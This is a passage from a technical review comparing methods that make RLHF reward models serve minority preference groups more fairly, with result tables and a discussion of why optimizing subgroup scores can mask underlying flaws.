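The researchers then trained a 7-billion-parameter language model and had GPT-4 compare the trained model's answers with the original model's on 50 new instructions. The table gives win rates for the first and second groups in each pair.

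| Pair of groups | MaxMin-RLHF | Single reward model, equal groups | Single reward model, ten to one |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 57.5% / 60.0% | 56.0% / 52.0% | 55.1% / 45.1% |
| P2 | 54.5% / 56.0% | 53.7% / 54.0% | 54.0% / 46.0% |
| P3 | 57.8% / 55.6% | 55.9% / 52.6% | 56.0% / 45.0% |

The middle column is a fairer comparison for MaxMin-RLHF than the last column, against which it looks strongest, because the paper describes training its separate reward models on evenly divided users. MaxMin-RLHF leads the middle column by 8 points for one group and by 1 to 3 points for the other five. All six differences favor MaxMin-RLHF, but none is convincing alone because a win rate based on 50 instructions has a standard error of about 7 points.

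### Giving struggling groups more weight

Group Robust Preference Optimization, from Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, needs no separate reward models. (Its abbreviation, GRPO, also belongs to an unrelated and better-known reinforcement learning algorithm.) It applies the idea of group DRO for classifiers to DPO, which trains the language model on comparisons directly. If $L_g(\pi)$ is the DPO loss of language model $\pi$ on group $g$, the method looks for

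$$\min_\pi \max_g L_g(\pi)$$

The prompt also names the group, so the model can learn to answer different groups differently.

In practice, the algorithm keeps a weight $\alpha_g$ for each group. At every step it draws a comparison at random, calculates the loss $\ell$, and updates the weight of the group that supplied the comparison:

$$\alpha_g \leftarrow \alpha_g \exp\!\left(\eta\,\frac{N}{N_g}\,\ell\right)$$

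It then rescales the weights to add up to 1 and updates the language model in proportion to the group's new weight. Here $\eta$ is a step size, $N$ is the total number of comparisons and $N_g$ is the number from the group. The factor $N/N_g$ makes up for how rarely the algorithm draws from a small group. Suppose two groups start with equal weights and have losses of 0.9 and 0.5. If the losses stayed the same for 500 steps with $\eta$ = 0.01, the first group would end up with about 88% of the weight.

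Training only for the worst group can make the average worse, so Ramesh and colleagues also offer a compromise:

$$(1-\chi)\sum_g \mu_g L_g(\pi) + \chi \max_g L_g(\pi)$$

The developer chooses $\chi$, between 0 and 1, and the ordinary group weights $\mu_g$. If one model has losses of 0.3 and 0.9 on two equally weighted groups, and another has a loss of 0.7 on both, the first has the lower average loss but the second has the lower worst-group loss. The second model scores better under the formula when $\chi$ is above one third. The paper leaves open how to choose $\chi$ for a real product.

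The researchers tested a squared-loss variant of the method on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. For each question, the country's most popular answer counted as the winner and a random other answer as the loser. The method lowered the loss and raised the accuracy for the worst-served country, compared with the same training without group weights. If the paper numbers the countries in the order it lists them, the two worst-served were Egypt and Japan, which had more data than India or China. Scarce data would then be unlikely to explain their worse results. The researchers suggest that these groups were already harder for the original language model.

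Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that the method would have had no significant advantage over standard training if the countries had been equally difficult and equally well represented. The test covered only the five countries used in training, so it couldn't show whether a sixth would have benefited.

### When the worst-served group is very small

A reward model trained only on a small group's comparisons may be too inaccurate to help that group. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, found this problem in MaxMin-RLHF. Their alternative assumes that people with different tastes still have something in common. The parameters of group $u$'s reward model are

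$$\theta_u = B\,w_u$$

where $B$ describes a few traits that matter to people in general, such as correctness and brevity, and $w_u$ is how much weight the group puts on each. Everyone's comparisons help to estimate $B$, so the small group's data only have to determine $w_u$.

In one task, the language model continued film reviews. Simulated majority users wanted short text, while minority users gave 70% weight to positive sentiment and 30% to brevity. In the other task, the model solved grade-school math problems, and the minority mainly wanted detailed, step-by-step explanations. The table gives average scores by the minority's standard. The last row gives the scores for max-min training with the true rewards instead of estimates.

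| Minority share of data | Reviews, MaxMin-RLHF | Reviews, SharedRep-RLHF | Mathematics, MaxMin-RLHF | Mathematics, SharedRep-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | not reported | not reported | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |
| True rewards | 0.808 | 0.808 | 0.415 | 0.415 |

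Sharing information helped most when the minority was tiny. In mathematics, MaxMin-RLHF did better than sharing once the minority supplied 15% of the data, perhaps because separate reward models then had enough examples and the shared traits had begun to limit the other method. But MaxMin-RLHF scored lower at 5% than at 1%, which extra data shouldn't cause, so differences between training runs may explain part of the pattern.

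Mukherjee and colleagues also derived an upper bound on the error in each group's reward model. The bound shrinks as the total number of comparisons grows, regardless of the group's size, which is too optimistic for the smallest groups. If a group supplied no comparisons, a million comparisons from other people would not show how much weight it puts on each trait.

These results show that data from the majority can help a minority when the two share some preferences, as they did by design in both tasks. The early-warning hypothesis depends on something closer to the reverse, that fixing a model's errors for a minority also helps elsewhere, which the experiments did not test.

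### Separate models for conflicting tastes

Preference-Aware RLHF instead keeps the groups' data apart. In *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026) simulated 60 raters: 20 who like concise answers, 20 who like detailed ones and 20 who like technical ones. The method sorts raters into three clusters by the answers they preferred and trains a small reward model for each cluster.

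| Group | One reward model | Preference-Aware RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| All raters | 46.9% | 67.9% |
| Group 0 | 41.2% | 68.8% |
| Group 1 | 56.2% | 63.5% |
| Group 2 | 40.3% | 73.1% |
| Gap between best and worst | 15.9 points | 9.6 points |

The paper calls group 1 the majority, although each simulated group had 20 members. This group went from best served to worst served, even though its accuracy rose. The gaps between groups are uncertain because the dataset has only 971 comparisons and the test used a quarter of the raters, which leaves about 80 comparisons per group. Chance alone would produce an average gap of about 9 points between three equally well-served groups, so the remaining 9.6-point gap may not reflect a real difference. The 21-point rise in overall accuracy is much too large to be due to chance.

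Real conflict between raters would produce a sharp rise once a reward model is given each rater's identity. Such a rise gives little reason to expect better answers to unfamiliar questions. Gopinadh and colleagues tested raters whose comparisons they had kept out of training, but these raters judged the same 20 prompts used in training.

### Making the scores equal

FaRM is the fine-tuning method that Li and colleagues used to narrow gaps in their audit of reward models. For pairs of answers that imitate the viewpoints of different groups, it minimizes

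$$(1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}\big[(r_\theta(x,a_1)-r_\theta(x,a_2))^2\big] + \lambda\,\|\theta-\theta_0\|^2$$

The first term penalizes the reward model for scoring the two viewpoints $a_1$ and $a_2$ differently. The second penalizes changes from the model's original parameters $\theta_0$, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms.

This training on imitated viewpoints also narrowed the gaps between groups in how well the reward models predicted real people's choices in PRISM. That is a modest form of transfer, but the gaps also shrink when a reward model's predictions move closer to chance. This can't be the whole explanation, because Li and colleagues report that agreement improved for some groups that the models had served poorly.

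The narrower gaps came with lower benchmark scores, including on safety, where one reward model fell from 92.7 to 87.5 and the other from 49.9 to 45.4. FaRM is thus a clear example of a smaller subgroup gap accompanying more errors elsewhere. The same flaw could still cause both group errors and safety errors, because the method equalizes scores without addressing why they differ.

*Towards Reward Fairness in RLHF* (2025) also tried to equalize scores, in this case between comparisons about helpfulness and those about harm, and found no significant change in accuracy on two benchmarks. This is unsurprising, because a reward model can even out its scores between prompts without changing any ranking.

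### Removing the shortcut

DynaCF works on the suspected cause instead of on a group's score. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, made altered copies of the answers that judges had chosen. Simple rules changed surface features such as formatting, wordiness, tone or stock phrases and kept the main content. During training, the method checks how much the reward model's preference depends on those features. If $m$ is the chosen answer's lead in score over the rejected one, and $m'$ is the lead of an altered copy, then the comparison's sensitivity and weight are

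$$s = \text{average of } |m-m'| + \mu \times \text{share of copies with } m'<0, \qquad w=\max(0.1,\;1-s)$$

where $\mu$ is an extra penalty for copies that lose to the rejected answer. If an answer leads by 2.0 and its plainer copy by 1.6, the comparison gets a weight of 0.6. If the plainer copy loses, with a lead of −0.3, the weight drops to the minimum of 0.1. The comparison stays in the data, but the model learns little from it while surface features account for so much of the lead.

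On Waterbirds, the equivalent would be to give less weight to images of waterbirds on water that the model classifies by the background. This increases the relative weight of exceptions, such as waterbirds on land, without anyone having to label them, although someone still has to list the cues to alter.

The researchers trained two sizes of reward model on one preference dataset and tested them on three benchmarks. In the hard comparisons of RM-Bench, the worse answer has the more appealing style. All figures are accuracies in percent.

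| Test | 4B model, standard | 4B model, DynaCF | 8B model, standard | 8B model, DynaCF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, easy | 91.3 | 91.1 | 90.3 | 90.4 |
| RM-Bench, hard | 41.3 | 50.0 | 49.8 | 54.4 |
| RM-Bench, safety | 80.5 | 88.7 | 90.2 | 91.3 |
| RewardBench, safety | 78.7 | 82.7 | 82.8 | 84.3 |
| RewardBench 2, safety | 73.3 | 79.4 | 78.9 | 81.8 |

Accuracy rose on the comparisons where the shortcut misleads and on safety tests from other datasets, but barely changed on the easy comparisons, which is what we would expect from a common flaw. Giving some examples less weight does not by itself explain the gains. Calculating the sensitivities only once, before training, gave 38.5% accuracy on the hard comparisons, below the 41.3% from standard training. The sensitivities helped only when the method kept updating them as the reward model changed.

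The shortcut persisted. The smaller reward model still scored 41 points lower on the hard comparisons than on the easy ones, and guessing would score 50%. Some of the safety gain may also come from questions in which the worse answer has the more attractive style, in which case the two improvements would partly be the same one measured on different subjects. Liu and colleagues didn't train a language model with the repaired reward models, so the effect on a chatbot's behavior is unknown.

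### Which tests the researchers ran

The experiments differ in how far they looked beyond the groups used in training.

| Method | Result on its target | People outside the training data | New prompts | Groups outside the training data | Safety test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | Small gains | Yes, with the same simulated tastes | Yes | No | No |
| Group Robust Preference Optimization | Worst-served country improved | No | From the same survey | No | No |
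| SharedRep-RLHF | Large gains for tiny minorities | No | From the same tasks | No | No |
| Preference-Aware RLHF | Large gain in accuracy | Yes, with the same simulated tastes | No | No | No |
| FaRM | Gap nearly halved | Yes | Yes | No | Worse |
| DynaCF | Less sensitivity to style | Not tested by group | Yes | Not tested by group | Better |

None of these studies trained for some groups and tested the result on others. Only FaRM and DynaCF included safety tests, and their results were opposite. FaRM forces scores together, while DynaCF reduces what the model learns from misleading cues. This contrast suggests that a repair's effect depends on whether it addresses the cause, but two methods tested on different data can't establish that.

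### Costs and uncertain groups

Helping a minority does not have to hurt the majority. *PAFO* (Zhao, Ni and colleagues, 2026) trained a specialist reward model for each group, then trained a single model to match each specialist's score margins on that group's comparisons. The final model uses information about the user but needs no group label.

| Reward model | First dataset, minority | First dataset, majority | Second dataset, minority | Second dataset, majority |
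|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 56.7% | 87.9% | 31.5% | 78.8% |
| Extra weight for the minority | 73.3% | 90.1% | 72.7% | 76.4% |
| P-RLHF, an earlier personalized method | 70.3% | 89.3% | 69.7% | 78.4% |
| PAFO | 75.0% | 91.1% | 74.5% | 78.7% |

On the second dataset, extra weight lowered the majority's score by more than two points, while PAFO barely lowered it. But P-RLHF had already produced most of the minority's gain, so the specialists that Zhao and colleagues added account for only about five more points. A trade-off is harder to avoid when a model can't distinguish between users and must give everyone the same answer.

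Methods that focus on the group with the highest loss can also waste training on a group whose members disagree too much for any model to predict. Regret-based training avoids this problem in principle.

Mislabeling which group users belong to does more damage when the group is small. Suppose 10% of users belong to a minority and a classifier labels each user correctly 90% of the time. It will label 18% of users as the minority, and half of them will actually belong to the majority. If a reward model is right on 95% of the majority's comparisons and 40% of the minority's, its accuracy on the minority will appear to be 67.5%. Half of any extra training meant for the minority would also use the majority's comparisons.

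Sorting people by their choices, as MaxMin-RLHF and Preference-Aware RLHF do, can reveal groups that nobody has named. In the simulations, though, the number of clusters matched the number of groups. Even then, Preference-Aware RLHF recovered the groups only roughly, scoring 0.44 on a scale where random sorting gets 0 and perfect sorting gets 1. A group that makes up 1% of users could easily be absorbed into a larger cluster. Clustering also finds people with similar preferences, who may not be the people a model harms.

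### Why a target stops being a good warning

A low subgroup score can reveal a flaw in a model because, before anyone intervenes, the flaw is one of the main things that lowers the score. Training on the score can raise it without fixing the flaw. Suppose one reward model ignores length and scores 85% on comparisons where the shorter answer is better, while another relies on length and scores 55%. The developer then trains the second model on many comparisons of this kind, all about cooking. It learns to prefer short answers to cooking questions and also scores 85%. The scores are now equal, but only the first model can be trusted on questions about medicine, where the second may still rely on length.

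The same can happen without further training if a developer makes many models and keeps the one with the best subgroup score. Some will score well because they lack the flaw, and others because they happen to suit that group or scored well by chance. The more strictly the developer selects on the score, the more the selection favors the second kind of model.

A target for the gap between subgroups is even easier to meet than a target for one subgroup's score, because lowering everyone else's accuracy also closes the gap. Li and colleagues point out that with $\lambda$ = 0, the ideal solution for FaRM is to give every answer the same score, which would reduce the gap to zero but make the reward model useless. *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (2026) makes fairness between groups a constraint when a reward model is first trained. If the constraint is equal accuracy, a model that is right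 60% of the time for every group satisfies it, while one that is right 95% of the time for one group and 85% for another does not. Developers therefore need to report each group's accuracy as well as the gap.

Reserving some groups for testing preserves part of the early warning. A developer with ten groups could train for the worst-served of seven and leave the other three out of the weighting. A second model would get the same data and amount of training but no group weights. If the first model does better on the three reserved groups, the weighting has helped groups it did not target. Repeating the experiment with different groups in reserve would show whether the result depended on which groups were chosen.

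The choice of groups matters because some can't be expected to improve together. For example, training for people who like brief answers should not help people who like long ones. A more useful test would train on comparisons where the longer answer lost and hold out comparisons where the more flattering answer lost. The held-out group should also not nearly duplicate a training group. If "questions in Spanish" is a training group and "medical questions in Spanish" is held out, a gain may only show that the two overlap.

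One study comes close to this design, though it examined decisions rather than preferences. *Guiding LLM Decision-Making with Fairness Reward Models* (2025) trained a reward model once to favor fairer reasoning and applied it to three kinds of task and four protected attributes without adjusting it for each. Gaps between groups narrowed in every task without a loss of accuracy. A repair can therefore carry over to new tasks, at least when the outcome is another measure of fairness. The study did not test for other alignment failures.

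Reserved groups also become less reliable as tests when developers use them repeatedly to choose between models. Suppose a developer tries 20 versions of a reward model, each with a true accuracy of 65%, and keeps the one that scores highest on 400 reserved comparisons. The winner's score will be about 4.5 points too high on average, so the developer needs fresh comparisons to measure the final version.

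Holding a group of people out of training to test a model has a moral downside, because the model gets extra training to serve others but not them. Developers can reduce this problem by holding out topics and surface cues instead of communities. When they need to test on communities, they can rotate which ones they leave out when training experimental models, then train the released model for all of them and check it on new members of each.
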